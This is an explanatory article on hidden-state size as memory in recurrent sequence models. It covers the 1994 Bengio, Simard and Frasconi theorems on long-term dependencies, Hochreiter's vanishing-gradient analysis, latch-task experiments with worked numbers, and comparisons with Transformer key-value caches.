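# Hidden-state size as memory in sequence models: the 1994 argument on long-term dependencies and later tests of large recurrent states

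## What is a hidden state, and how is its size counted?

A recurrent neural network is a model for sequences such as text, speech or a run of measurements. It takes in one element at a time, and between elements it keeps a set of numbers, the hidden state, which is its only record of what came before. In its general form the rule is

h_t = f(h_{t−1}, x_t)

where x_t is the input at step t, h_t is the state after that step, and f is a function that training adjusts. The same f applies at every step. A second function turns the state into an output, for instance a prediction of the next word. Nothing else passes from one step to the next, so if a detail of the first input matters at step 500, every state from h_1 to h_499 has to contain it in some form. A long-term dependency is a case of this kind, where the correct output depends on an input from many steps earlier.

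The simplest network that fits the rule is

h_t = tanh(W h_{t−1} + U x_t + b)

Here the matrix W weights the old state, the matrix U weights the new input, b is a constant, and tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. Each entry of h_t is one unit, or neuron. Suppose there are two units and the input is a single number. Let the first unit compute tanh(0.5 × its own old value + the input), and let the second compute tanh(the first unit's old value). Starting from zero, the inputs 1, 0 and −1 give these states:

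| Step | Input | First unit | Second unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | tanh(0 + 1) = 0.762 | tanh(0) = 0 |
| 2 | 0 | tanh(0.381 + 0) = 0.363 | tanh(0.762) = 0.642 |
| 3 | −1 | tanh(0.182 − 1) = −0.674 | tanh(0.363) = 0.348 |

After the third input, the network holds only two numbers, −0.674 and 0.348. If the first input had been 0 instead of 1, they would be −0.762 and 0. The difference between these two final states is the only information left about the first input.

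Two hidden units are enough for some tasks. In *Finding Structure in Time*, Elman (1990) built a network with two hidden units whose values return as extra inputs at the next step. He fed it a stream of 3,000 bits in which every third bit was the exclusive-or of the two before it (1 if they differed, 0 if they matched). After 600 passes through the stream, the network's prediction error dropped at every third bit, the only predictable one. One unit responded to runs of identical bits and the other to alternating bits.

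### Sending the error back through time

Training a network requires knowing, for each weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the error. This takes care in a recurrent network, because the same weight acts at every step and so affects the error by many routes. The standard method, backpropagation through time, starts by unrolling the network. *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio, 2012) describes this as making a copy of the model for each time step, which turns the recurrence into an ordinary deep network with one layer per step and the same weights in every layer.

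The calculation then runs from the last step to the first. Werbos (1990), in *Backpropagation Through Time*, gives the reason: the derivative at step t depends on the derivative at step t + 1, so nobody can compute the earlier one until the later one is known. In symbols, the effect of an early state h_k on the error E_t at a later step t is

∂E_t/∂h_k = ∂E_t/∂h_t × J_t × J_{t−1} × … × J_{k+1}

Each J_i is a Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives that describes how a small change in one state affects the next. The product of these matrices comes from the chain rule, with one factor for each step between k and t. For the tanh network, J_i is the matrix W with each row multiplied by 1 − h², where h is the new value of that row's unit.

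In the two-unit example, the Jacobian at step 3 has the rows (0.273, 0) and (0.879, 0). A small increase in the first unit at step 2 therefore changes the first unit at step 3 by 0.273 times as much, and the second unit by 0.879 times as much. The second column is zero because neither unit depends on the second unit's previous value. Carrying an error from step 3 back to the state at step 1 multiplies it by two such matrices, and carrying it back from step 500 multiplies it by 499. The gradient for a weight is the sum of the contributions from every step at which the weight was used. The behaviour of these long products underlies the vanishing gradient problem, which Yoshua Bengio, Patrice Simard and Paolo Frasconi analysed in 1994.

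Training also needs a lot of memory that the finished model does not. Werbos points out that the backward pass uses intermediate values from the whole sequence, so the computer has to store them. After training, the model can discard each state once it has computed the next. State size is the size of the one state it still has to keep.

### Units, numbers and bits

Researchers measure the state's size in three ways. The oldest is to count units. In the tanh network this gives the same result as counting numbers, but in other networks the two counts can differ. Each unit of the long short-term memory network (LSTM), a 1997 design, passes on two numbers, an internal cell value and an output. Some newer models use complex numbers, and *Interdomain Attention* (2026) counts each complex number as two numbers.

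Counting the numbers in the state is therefore the safer measure, and it is what "state size" normally means in recent work. *StateX* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines it this way. Readers still have to check what the count covers, because some papers report it per head (one of several parallel memories in a layer), some per layer and some for the whole model.

The third measure is the size in bits, which is the count of numbers multiplied by the bits that store each one. *Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) defines it more generally as the logarithm of the number of different states the model can be in. A state of 1,000 numbers at 32 bits each takes up 32,000 bits. A token, meaning a word or piece of a word, takes about 15.6 bits to specify if the vocabulary has 50,000 entries, so 32,000 bits can hold a little over 2,000 tokens. The paper adds that a model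 with enough room to store its input may still not learn to do so.

Size in bits matters in practice because engineers can change it without changing how many numbers the state holds. Shin (2026), in *Joint KV-Cache and Recurrent-State Quantization in Hybrid Linear-Attention LLMs*, stored the state of Qwen3.5-4B, an open-weight language model, at 8 bits per number instead of 16. The model predicted ordinary text as well as before, but its accuracy on 200 school mathematics problems fell from 60% to 34.5%. Carrying each rounding error forward into the next update brought the accuracy back to 60%. The effect of halving the bits therefore depended on the task and the rounding method, so a state's nominal size in bits is best read as an upper limit on what it can remember.

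### State is not parameters

People usually describe a model's size by its parameters, the weights learned in training. Parameters are a different kind of memory from the state. They stay the same whatever the model reads, while the state starts afresh with each sequence and changes at every step. The two-unit network has eight parameters (four in W, two in U, two in b) and a state of two numbers, or 64 bits at 32 bits each. A tanh network with 1,000 units and 100 inputs has 1,101,000 parameters and a state of 1,000 numbers. Doubling its units doubles the state but nearly quadruples the parameters, because W has an entry for every pair of units.

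*Capacity and Trainability in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Collins, Sohl-Dickstein and Sussillo, 2016) measured how much parameters and hidden units could store in the recurrent designs common at the time. Each parameter stored about five bits of information about the task, and each hidden unit stored about one real number from the input history.

Current recurrent language models still have far more parameters than numbers in their state, though the gap is much narrower than in the tanh network. Shen and colleagues list a gated linear attention model with 1.37 billion parameters and a state of 12.6 million numbers, and a Mamba-2 model with 1.34 billion parameters and a state of 25.0 million. In both, the state is less than 2% of the parameter count. Changing how the first model arranges its state increased it to 18.9 million numbers, while the parameter count stayed at 1.37 billion. A model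 with more parameters may therefore have no more room for its input than a smaller one.

### Vectors, matrices and a cache that grows

A tanh network could not reach such sizes, because its state is a vector, a single list of numbers, and with 12.6 million units W would need nearly 160 trillion entries. Newer recurrent models reach these sizes by making the state a set of matrices. Linear attention and related models combine a "key" vector and a "value" vector from each token and write the result into a matrix, whose number of entries is the product of the two vectors' lengths. These models don't need a weight connecting every pair of entries in the matrix.

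Qwen3.5-4B has 24 recurrent layers of this type. Each layer has 32 heads, and each head stores a 128 by 128 matrix. The state therefore holds 16,384 numbers per head, 524,288 per layer and about 12.6 million in total, however long the text is.

The Transformer, the design behind most large language models since 2017, is instead built around softmax attention, which *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) defines in terms of queries, keys and values. The layer computes three vectors from each token: a query, for searching the tokens; a key, which the layer compares with queries; and a value, which is the content the token can contribute to the output. The layer takes the dot product of the current query with every key so far and divides each result by the square root of the number of entries in a key. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights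 that add up to one, and the output is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight. The layer can therefore use a token from 10,000 steps back as directly as the last one.

The price is that the model must keep every key and every value. This store is the key-value cache, and it grows with each token. Its size is

2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × tokens

with the 2 there because keys and values both take up space. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) works this out for Llama-3-70B, a Transformer with 80 layers. At 16 bits per number each token adds 327,680 bytes, and a text of 128,000 tokens needs about 42 gigabytes on top of the model's own weights. Sharing keys and values between heads makes each token cheaper, but the growth remains linear.

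The cache can also be treated as a kind of hidden state. Oren, Hassid and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers are Multi-State RNNs*, write the Transformer as a recurrence whose state gains a row at every step, and *Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures* (2024) uses the terms "fixed states" and "dynamic states". Whatever the terms, the two architectures behave differently. A recurrent network has to choose what to keep as the input arrives, before it is clear what will be needed. A Transformer retains its whole history and can often put off that choice until the information is needed, as Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026) observe in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*.

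Qwen3.5-4B allows a direct comparison because it is a hybrid model, with 8 layers of softmax attention among its 24 recurrent ones. Shin describes this mixture as the pattern of the leading open-weight families in 2026. The attention layers add 16,384 numbers per token. Set beside a tanh network of 1,000 units, the counts are:

| Memory | After 1 token | After 768 tokens | After 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
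| Vector state, 1,000 units | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Matrix states of Qwen3.5-4B | 12.6 million | 12.6 million | 12.6 million |
| Key-value cache of Qwen3.5-4B | 16,384 | 12.6 million | 1.64 billion |

The model's fixed state is larger than its cache below 768 tokens and smaller beyond that. The crossing point depends on the design. *Stuffed Mamba* (2024) calculates that the state of one Mamba-2 layer is the same size as the cache for only 128 tokens in a standard attention layer of the same width. A fixed state therefore need not be small, and on a short input a recurrent model may have more memory than a Transformer would use.

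### How long, and how much

A task can make two separate demands on a model's memory: duration (the number of steps between when an input arrives and when it is needed) and amount (the number of bits the model must hold at once). Elman's exclusive-or stream required the model to remember only the previous bit, and he wrote that harder tests would need inputs of several bits as well as "greater temporal extent".

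How long a model must remember information and how much it must remember can vary independently. If a sequence opens with a 0 or a 1, continues with 1,000 irrelevant symbols, and ends with a request for the opening symbol, the model must remember one bit for 1,000 steps. If a random pattern of 1,000 bits arrives in a single step and the model must reproduce it at the next, the model must remember 1,000 bits for one step.

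Most tests of memory combine two demands: how much a model must remember and for how long. Jelassi and colleagues had models read up to 300 random letters and then repeat them in order. At full length, a model must store about 1,410 bits and keep each letter for about 300 steps. Longer documents also usually contain more to remember and put the beginning further back, so a drop in accuracy on long inputs is hard to interpret on its own. A state too small to hold the information can't explain why a network loses a single bit, because one number can hold it. But if a network fails to repeat the 300 letters, its state may have been too small, or it may never have learned to use the state it had.

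## What did Bengio, Simard and Frasconi show in 1994?

In the early 1990s, experiments by Bengio and by Mozer found that recurrent networks trained with gradient descent learned the short-term patterns in a sequence but not the long-term ones. *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult* (Bengio, Simard and Frasconi, 1994), published in IEEE Transactions on Neural Networks, attributes this to a trade-off. The more firmly a network holds a bit in memory, the weaker the training signal for learning which bit to hold.

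Bengio, Simard and Frasconi set three requirements for a system that learns to use past inputs. It must be able to store information for any length of time, resist noise (including any input irrelevant to the answer), and have parameters that can be trained in reasonable time. They call the long-term storage of definite bits latching, which is useful only if later irrelevant inputs do not erase those bits. A network can meet the first two requirements together, but the theorems show that gradient descent then has trouble training it.

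### A task that needs one bit

They devised a very small task to test all three requirements at once. The network reads a sequence of T inputs and must then classify it as one of two types. Only the first L inputs depend on the type, and L is much smaller than T. The later inputs are Gaussian noise (random numbers centred on zero), so the network must retain one bit of information for T − L steps.

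A complete network would have to recognise the type and then remember it. Bengio and colleagues test only the second step. They let gradient descent choose the first L inputs to the memory, with one set of values for each type. In a complete network, another module would compute those values and would receive the same error signal that adjusts them here. If gradient descent can't find good values when it sets them directly, it can't train a module to produce them either. The target for the final output is 0.8 for one type and −0.8 for the other.

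### One neuron as a memory

The network that attempts this task is a single neuron that feeds back to itself:

a_t = w tanh(a_{t−1}) + h_t

The state a_t is one number, h_t is the input, w is the weight of the neuron's connection to itself, and the output is tanh(a_t).

Suppose the inputs are all zero. With w between 0 and 1, the state drifts to zero from any starting point, so the neuron retains nothing. With w above 1, there are two stable resting values, one positive and one negative, which solve a = w tanh(a). The state moves to the resting value that shares its sign, so the sign stores one bit. Bengio and colleagues point out that inputs smaller than a threshold, h*, never change the sign, however long they continue. Larger inputs do if they last long enough, which is how the neuron stores a new bit.

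At w = 1.25 the resting value is 0.888, because tanh(0.888) is 0.7104 and 1.25 × 0.7104 is 0.888. To find the tolerance, imagine a constant input pushing against the stored sign. It lowers the resting value, and the resting value disappears once it reaches the point where the curve w tanh(a) has a slope of exactly 1. This happens where tanh²(a) = 1 − 1/w, which gives tanh(a) = 0.447 and a = 0.481. The tolerance is then

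h* = w tanh(a) − a = 0.559 − 0.481 = 0.078

A steady opposing input of 0.07 leaves the bit in place, and one of 0.09 eventually flips it.

The derivative of one state with respect to the state before it is w(1 − tanh²(a)). At the resting value this is 1.25 × (1 − 0.505), or about 0.62. A small change in the state is therefore 62% as large one step later, and after 20 steps only 0.00007 of it remains. This shrinking is what makes the memory robust, since it pulls the state back after a disturbance. It also wipes out the effect of a small change in an early input, and gradient descent has nothing else to go on. The same calculation for other weights gives:

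| Weight w | Resting value | Tolerance h* | Derivative over 1 step | Derivative over 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.55 | 0.02 | 0.82 | 0.02 |
| 1.25 | 0.89 | 0.08 | 0.62 | 7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1.5 | 1.29 | 0.21 | 0.39 | 8 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 2 | 1.92 | 0.53 | 0.17 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

Raising w from 1.25 to 2 makes the memory almost seven times as tolerant of disturbances, but it makes the 20-step derivative more than 100 billion times smaller. The gradient also vanishes when the weight is below 1. At w = 0.5, the derivative is at most 0.5 per step, or about one millionth over 20 steps, and the neuron stores nothing.

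### The theorems

The general argument replaces the neuron with any system of the form

a_t = M(a_{t−1}) + u_t

where the state a_t is a vector of any length, u_t is the input, and M is a differentiable map. Its derivative M′ is the Jacobian. Bengio and colleagues show that systems whose inputs enter in some other way can take this form too, with some extra state variables.

Attractors take the place of the resting values. M maps an attractor X onto itself, and X may be a single point, a repeating cycle or an infinite set of states. X is hyperbolic if all the eigenvalues of M′ are below 1 in absolute value at every point of X. (An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches a vector without changing its direction.) The basin of attraction of X contains every state that would end up at X if no more input arrived.

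Bengio, Simard and Frasconi define a smaller region inside the basin, the reduced attracting set Γ(X), because being in the right basin isn't enough for safe storage. A state y belongs to Γ(X) if, for every l ≥ 1, the derivative of l successive applications of M at y has only eigenvalues below 1. Once its state is in Γ(X), the system stays robustly latched to X unless the inputs push the state out.

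For the neuron at w = 1.25, the basin of the positive resting value contains every a above 0, but Γ contains only those above 0.481. Between 0 and 0.481, the state would still drift to the positive resting value if left alone, but small disturbances grow there. The tolerance of 0.078 is the constant push that moves the resting value to the edge of Γ.

Theorem 1 covers states outside the safe region. If |M′| is above 1 everywhere in a small ball around a state x, then the ball contains another state y with

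‖M(x) − M(y)‖ > ‖x − y‖

So some neighbouring states move apart. Bengio and colleagues conclude that any uncertainty about the state grows exponentially in this part of the basin, and that a little noise may carry the state into the wrong basin. Near a = 0, the neuron with w = 1.25 magnifies a small difference between states by about 25% per step.

Theorem 2, a standard result, gives the opposite case: where |M′| is below 1 throughout a convex region, M brings every pair of states in it closer together. Theorem 3 turns this into a guarantee against noise. Take the path that the state would follow without input, and suppose that |M′| is below some λ_t < 1 everywhere within a distance d of it. If every input satisfies

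‖u_t‖ < (1 − λ_t)d

the state never strays more than d from the path. The proof takes one line. A deviation of at most d shrinks to at most λ_t d, the new input adds less than (1 − λ_t)d, and the total stays below d. For the neuron resting at 0.888 with d = 0.2, the steepest slope in range is 0.805, so the theorem guarantees safety for inputs up to 0.039. That is half the true tolerance, because the theorem assumes the worst slope at every step.

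Theorem 4 gives the price. If the inputs leave the system robustly latched to X after time 0, then

∂a_t/∂a_0 = M′(a_{t−1}) × M′(a_{t−2}) × … × M′(a_0) → 0 as t → ∞

Every factor is below 1 in size, so the product shrinks towards zero. It shrinks exponentially as long as the factors stay below some fixed number less than 1. Theorems 3 and 4 both depend on λ. A smaller λ allows more noise, because (1 − λ)d is larger, but makes the gradient vanish faster, because λ^t is smaller.

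The definition of Γ uses the Jacobian's eigenvalues, but the proof of Theorem 4 needs the Jacobian's norm (size) to be below 1. The two are equivalent for one neuron but can differ for larger states. For example, the matrix with rows (0.5, 10) and (0, 0.5) has both eigenvalues equal to 0.5, but it can stretch a vector more than tenfold in one step. In the companion paper *Credit Assignment through Time*, Bengio and Frasconi write the condition as |M′| < 1, which is the safer reading.

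### Why recent steps dominate the weight gradient

The vanishing derivatives hamper training because every term of the weight gradient contains one. With C_t for the error at step t and W for the weights, the sum over earlier steps τ is:

∂C_t/∂W = Σ_τ ∂C_t/∂a_t × ∂a_t/∂a_τ × ∂a_τ/∂W

The middle factor is the product that tends to zero by Theorem 4, so in a latched network the terms from the last few steps make up nearly all of the sum. At w = 1.25, a contribution from 20 steps back has about 0.00007 times the weight of an equally large one from the current step. A higher learning rate scales both equally, so their ratio does not change.

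A slightly different W might still have sent the early state into the other basin and corrected the answer. Crossing into that basin would change the final state abruptly, but the gradient measures only the effect of infinitesimal changes, which the attractor has already damped out.

Bengio and colleagues give an example with two modules. Module A detects an event at time 0 and passes its output to module B, which has to remember it until time T. Before B has learned to latch (hold the output in its state), A's output has hardly any influence on the error at T, so A gets almost no training signal. Once B can latch, A's output does affect the error, but the derivative used to train A has shrunk to almost nothing, so A is still hard to train.

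### What the theorems leave open

These results are for networks that store information with hyperbolic attractors. They extend to stable cycles and to a state that jumps quickly from one stable attractor to another, as in a finite-state machine. Bengio and colleagues leave open the case of chaotic attractors. They also consider a state exactly on the boundary between two basins, where a tiny change determines which basin it enters and the derivative does not vanish. They expect this to be very rare, since the state moves in discrete steps and only a vanishingly small fraction of inputs would keep it on the boundary.

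Bengio, Simard and Frasconi say that gradient descent "becomes increasingly inefficient when the temporal span of the dependencies increases", not that training must fail. Prior knowledge can help set the connections or starting weights, and so can short examples. On the latch and parity tasks, training first on short sequences quickly brought the network to the right region.

Bengio, Simard and Frasconi do not argue that long memory needs a large state. Their theorems hold for a state of any dimension, and the state in their main example is one-dimensional. In the introduction they mention an older type of network with "limited storage capabilities", but that limit comes from its wiring, in which the recurrent neurons feed back only to themselves. They do not say in the conclusion how many units a network should have.

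The appendix comes close to the subject of hidden-state size, with a proof for networks in which only some of the units take part in latching. The gradient can flow through the other units, so training can make progress in some directions. But the parameters that control what to detect, what to store and when to switch still receive very little signal, so spare units alone don't solve the problem.

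### The experiments

In the first experiment on the neuron, three inputs carried the class (L = 3) and the sequences had 20 steps. Bengio and colleagues varied the initial weight and the noise variance, and did 18 runs for each pair of settings. Training very rarely succeeded when the noise was large or the initial weight was small.

They then increased the sequence length T, keeping the noise variance at 0.2 and the initial weight w at 1.25. Success became extremely rare at large T, which they take as evidence that error information does not get back to the early inputs. But the experiment does not isolate that cause, because the noise was also large compared with the input the neuron can tolerate. Gradient descent adjusted only the inputs, so w stayed at 1.25, where the neuron tolerates a constant input of 0.078. Noise with a variance of 0.2 has a standard deviation of 0.447, nearly six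 times as much.

Random noise partly cancels out, so a constant push is only a rough comparison. But treating the neuron as linear near its resting value leads to the same conclusion. The state would fluctuate around 0.888 with a standard deviation of about 0.57, which puts zero only 1.6 standard deviations away. Over a long sequence, the neuron would often lose its bit even if the early inputs were ideal. The failures at large T therefore reflect both a vanishing gradient and a memory too weak for the noise. For the neuron to tolerate a constant push of even one standard deviation of the input noise, w would have to be about 1.9.

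A larger set of experiments compared six training methods on three tasks:

- The latch task again used one neuron, with three parameters: w and one initial input for each class.
- In the two-sequence task, a network of five units and 25 parameters had to recognise which of two short random patterns opened the sequence, and remember it to the end.
- In the parity task, a network of two units and seven parameters had to report whether the number of 1s in a sequence of 1s and −1s was odd.

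Sequence lengths ranged from T/2 to T, so that the networks could not learn from short sequences first. All parameters started between −0.5 and 0.5. The latch neuron therefore began with w well below 1, where it stores nothing and its gradient also fades.

Three of the methods were forms of backpropagation, and the plain version did worst of the three. The pseudo-Newton method, which takes larger steps in directions where the error surface is flat, consistently did better. A time-weighted version, which makes this correction separately for every time step, appeared to do better still. All three got worse as the sequences grew longer.

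The other three methods avoid the ordinary gradient. Simulated annealing makes random moves and sometimes accepts a worse result, less often as the search goes on. It did well on every task but needed at least ten times as much training. Multi-grid random search tries random points near the best one so far and keeps only improvements. It was faster but failed on parity, probably because it got stuck in local minima. Discrete error propagation replaces the smooth neurons with on-off units and sends back whole jumps of +2 or −2, chosen at random so that they match the gradient on average. This signal does not fade as it travels around a loop. The paper describes the results as reasonably good on all three tasks, and only this method and annealing solved parity.

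The numbers in the companion paper are more mixed. For the longest sequences in the two-sequence task, Bengio and Frasconi report these averages over at least 20 trials:

| Method | Final error | Sequences used in training |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-Newton | 29% | 2,500 |
| Time-weighted pseudo-Newton | 14% | 2,700 |
| Multi-grid random search | 6% | 6,400 |
| Discrete error propagation | 22% | 2,100 |
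| Simulated annealing | 11% | 43,000 |

Guessing would give 50% error. Discrete error propagation looks much weaker here than in the summary, and the two random searches made the fewest errors. A different type of model, with seven discrete states and a learning rule that passes back target states instead of gradients, reached 0% error after about 2,900 sequences.

The two-sequence task also shows that lack of capacity did not cause the networks' failures. In *Hierarchical Recurrent Neural Networks for Long-Term Dependencies*, El Hihi and Bengio used the task again with an ordinary recurrent network, knowing that some set of weights would solve it perfectly. Those weights were still hard to find with backpropagation on long sequences.

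### Hochreiter's earlier analysis

Sepp Hochreiter had identified the vanishing gradient problem three years earlier in his diploma thesis at the Technical University of Munich, *Untersuchungen zu dynamischen neuronalen Netzen* (Hochreiter, 1991). Bengio later co-wrote a chapter, *Evaluating Benchmark Problems by Random Guessing* (Schmidhuber, Hochreiter and Bengio, 1999), that credits Hochreiter as the first to show the problem.

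Hochreiter's later article *The Vanishing Gradient Problem During Learning Recurrent Neural Nets and Problem Solutions* gives the analysis in English. It traces an error backwards from one unit to another over q steps. The error can take many paths through the network, and each path multiplies it by q factors, each of which is a unit's slope times a connection's weight. If all these factors are below 1 in absolute value, every path's contribution shrinks exponentially with q.

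For the logistic function, a common choice at the time, the slope is never above 0.25. Every factor is then below 1 unless some weight is at least 4, so gradients tend to vanish from the very start of training, when weights are small. Larger weights do not solve the problem, because they drive the units to the flat ends of the curve, where the slope falls faster than the weight grows. For n logistic units with no weight larger than w_max, and w_max below 4/n, the total factor over q steps is at most

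n × (n × w_max / 4)^q

With 10 units and weights of at most 0.2, an error shrinks by at least 99.999% over 20 steps. Adding units gives the error more paths, but the contributions from those paths can cancel.

This argument needs no attractors and does not depend on whether the network is storing anything. Bengio and colleagues add that when a network escapes the small-weight regime by learning to store information through latching, its gradient vanishes again.

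Hochreiter also describes the problem as a loss of information. A stable network maps its possible states into an ever smaller volume, so differences between them fade. The one-neuron latch keeps the sign of its state but loses nearly everything else about the past, including how large the early inputs were.

One solution is to add each input to the old state, a_t = a_{t−1} + h_t, which makes the derivative exactly 1. The gradient then does not vanish over any number of steps, but as Hochreiter notes, later irrelevant inputs disturb the stored value. Seventeen steps of noise with variance 0.2 would shift it with a standard deviation of 1.8, and nothing would correct the shift. The LSTM combines this kind of unit with gates that keep unwanted inputs out.

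His article also indicates how short "long-term" was in practice. The task was to repeat the first symbol of a sequence at the end. With a delay of 4 steps, networks trained by real-time recurrent learning, another gradient method, succeeded in 22% to 78% of trials, depending on the learning rate. With a delay of 10 steps, none had succeeded after 5 million sequences. The number of symbols also grew with the delay, and the networks grew from 36 weights to 144, so the delay may not account for all of the drop.

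### The 1995 extension to Markov models

The 1994 theorems do not cover hidden Markov models, which speech recognisers of the period relied on. Such a model is always in one of n discrete states and moves between them at random, according to a matrix of transition probabilities. Each row of this matrix adds up to 1, so the Jacobian has a norm (the largest row sum) of exactly 1, between the shrinking and growing cases. Bengio and Frasconi's *Diffusion of Context and Credit Information in Markovian Models* (1995) showed that long-term dependencies are a problem for these models too.

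The product of the transition matrices for all the steps between two states gives the effect of the earlier state on the later one. Unless the transition probabilities are all 0 or 1, the rows of this product usually become more alike as the number of steps grows, and once they are identical the later state no longer depends on the earlier one. For example, in a two-state model that stays in its current state with probability 0.99, the difference between the rows is multiplied by 0.98 at each step. After 100 steps, the chance that the model is in the state it started in is 57%, close to the 50% it would be if the starting state had no effect.

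Learning in a Markov model suffers for the same reason, because the training algorithm sends credit back through the same product of matrices. Storage and gradients both improve as the transitions approach certainty, whereas in a recurrent network improving one worsens the other. But an ordinary hidden Markov model with fully certain transitions can only cycle through its states. Models whose transitions depend on the input can have near-certain transitions and still compute something useful.

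Bengio and Frasconi tested this with sequences in which the last symbol depended on the first. Fully connected models with exactly the right number of states learned the dependency in only 1 of 160 trials. Models with three times as many states, and only 20% of the possible connections, did much better, but their success rate also fell to zero once the dependency was long enough.

This is the closest they come in this early work to recommending a larger state, and their reason concerns training. The smaller model already had enough states to represent the task, since a model of the same size had generated the data. Sparse connections slow the mixing of the rows, which makes the dependency easier to learn. They also warn that extra states may make the model worse on new examples.

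### Solving the latch task by guessing

The test problems soon drew criticism. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber reported in *LSTM can Solve Hard Long Time Lag Problems* that guessing weights at random could solve such problems faster than the methods other researchers had promoted with them. Schmidhuber and colleagues then tested random guessing on sequences of 500 to 600 steps. They drew every weight at random between −100 and 100, and repeated this until the network classified all 100 training sequences correctly.

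Guessing the parameters solved the latch task in 6 guesses on average over 40 runs, while several of the 1994 methods needed 1,600 trials. There are only three parameters, and it is almost enough for w to be positive, one initial input positive and the other negative. Only eight combinations of signs are possible, so guessing finds a suitable one quickly.

Other tasks gave more varied results:

| Task | Average number of guesses |
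|---|---|
| Latch, with free initial inputs | 6 |
| Latch, with fixed inputs and three weights to find | 22 |
| Two-sequence, class given by 1 input | 718 |
| Two-sequence, class given by 3 inputs | about 68,000 |
| Parity, without noise | 2,906 |
| Parity, with noise | 41,400 |

The parity figures are for the same small network as in 1994. Each guess may be tested on up to 100 sequences, so these numbers aren't directly comparable with counts of training sequences. Still, it was clearly hard to guess weights for the two-sequence task with three relevant inputs, because the network has to recognise a pattern as well as hold a bit, and recognising the pattern takes more precise weights.

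The objection seriously weakens the latch task as evidence that a new training method is powerful, but it weakens the claim about gradient descent much less. At w = 50, a typical size for a guess, the neuron keeps its bit under constant inputs of up to about 47, and its derivative over one step is about 7 × 10⁻⁴². Guessing succeeds there because the bit is almost impossible to erase and the exact weights don't matter, while gradient descent would fail to make progress because the error surface is flat in every direction. The starting ranges also differed greatly, from −0.5 to 0.5 in the 1994 comparison and from −100 to 100 for the guesses, and Schmidhuber and colleagues note that the choice of range can decide the result. They do not recommend guessing as a way to train networks, since realistic tasks have too many parameters or need too much precision. But their latch result does show that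 the task needs only a single number as state, since one number with a suitable weight carried the bit through more than 500 steps of noise.

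## Does remembering something for longer need a larger state?

Remembering something for longer does not need a larger state, provided the amount to remember stays the same. *Memory in Deep Time-Series Models* (2026) treats capacity and persistence as independent, since a memory of fixed size can last as long as the model is in use, and one that grows with the data can still discard old entries quickly. The one-neuron latch is a simple example. In some of the 1994 experiments, the noise was uniform between −0.2 and 0.2. With w = 1.5, the neuron keeps its sign under a constant opposing input of 0.21, so once it has settled, this noise can never flip it, whether the sequence has 20 steps or 20 million. Bengio and colleagues note that the best solution to the latch task is the same for all sequence lengths, although simulated annealing took longer to find it on longer sequences.

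Gaussian noise is unbounded, so each step carries a small risk of flipping the state, and the total risk grows with the length of the sequence. Increasing w reduces the risk at each step without adding to the state, which is still a single number.

Some tasks require storing more information as the delay grows. A network that must answer after exactly 1,000 steps, without a cue, has to count them, and the count takes about 10 bits. Returning every past input requires storing even more. *Memory Determines Learning Direction* (2025) measures how well a linear readout can reconstruct the input at each delay and adds up the results. This total cannot exceed the number of dimensions in the state.

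### More neurons store more bits

Suppose the state has m latch neurons, each with its own input and no connection to the others:

a_t(i) = w tanh(a_{t−1}(i)) + h_t(i), for i = 1, …, m

At w = 1.25, each neuron rests at 0.888 or −0.888. Every combination of signs is an attractor, so m neurons have 2^m attractors and store m bits. For example, ten neurons have 1,024 attractors and store ten bits.

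The Jacobian is now an m by m matrix, with the one-neuron derivatives on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. At rest each derivative is still 0.62, so a state of 1,000 such neurons loses its training signal as fast as a single neuron.

Using the extra neurons as identical backup copies of one bit doesn't help either, because copies with the same input flip together. Adding up their outputs multiplies the gradient from every step by m, so the early steps still contribute the same tiny share. Copies with independent noise would be more useful, because a majority vote could tolerate a few flips. Each copy could then use a smaller w, and its gradient would fade more slowly.

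This argument covers separate neurons that store bits in hyperbolic attractors. Johnston, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the problem of learning long-term dependencies in recurrent neural networks*, trained more than 40,000 recurrent networks and found that they can learn dynamics that do not correspond to such attractors. Connecting the neurons also lets them serve different functions, which can matter even when the network stores only one bit.

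### Choosing which bit to keep

In the latch task, the useful inputs always come first. *Understanding Feature Selection and Feature Memorization in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhu, Mao and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Flagged-1-Bit test, in which the useful input can come at any step. At each step the network receives a random information bit and a flag, each either 1 or −1. The flag is 1 at one randomly chosen step and −1 at all the others. After n steps, a linear classifier must use the state to identify the information bit that arrived when the flag was 1. An architecture passes if, for every n, some choice of weights, starting state and classifier makes no errors. The test is about what a network can represent, whether or not training would find the right weights.

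Zhu and colleagues explain the difficulty with one plain unit:

s_t = tanh(U s_{t−1} + W₁ x_t + W₂ F_t)

W₁ should be large compared with U to load the flagged bit over whatever the state already contains, but U should be large compared with W₁ to hold the bit against later noise. The weights are the same at every step, so they can't change between loading and holding. In simulations of 20 steps with the flag at step 10, a unit with U = 0.8 and W₁ = 0.9 loaded the bit and then lost it. With U = 2 and W₁ = 0.7, old noise stayed in the state and the bit never loaded cleanly.

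According to Zhu and colleagues' theorems, a plain network fails the test with one state dimension and passes with two. Their proofs replace tanh with a piecewise-linear function, which leaves numbers between −1 and 1 unchanged and sets anything outside that range to the nearer limit. They argue that this changes the network's smoothness but not what it can express.

The one-dimensional result is too strong, however. Their definition of a plain network includes a constant term, which their explanation sets to zero. With that term, one unit can pass:

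s_t = tanh(10 s_{t−1} + x_t + 5F_t + 5), starting from s_0 = −1

Without a flag, the last two terms cancel and the state stays near −1, since an input of 1 is too small to offset −10. At the flag, those terms add up to 10, which cancels the old state and leaves tanh(x), or about ±0.76. From then on, the factor of 10 pushes the state to 1 or −1 and holds it there. The piecewise-linear function gives the same result.

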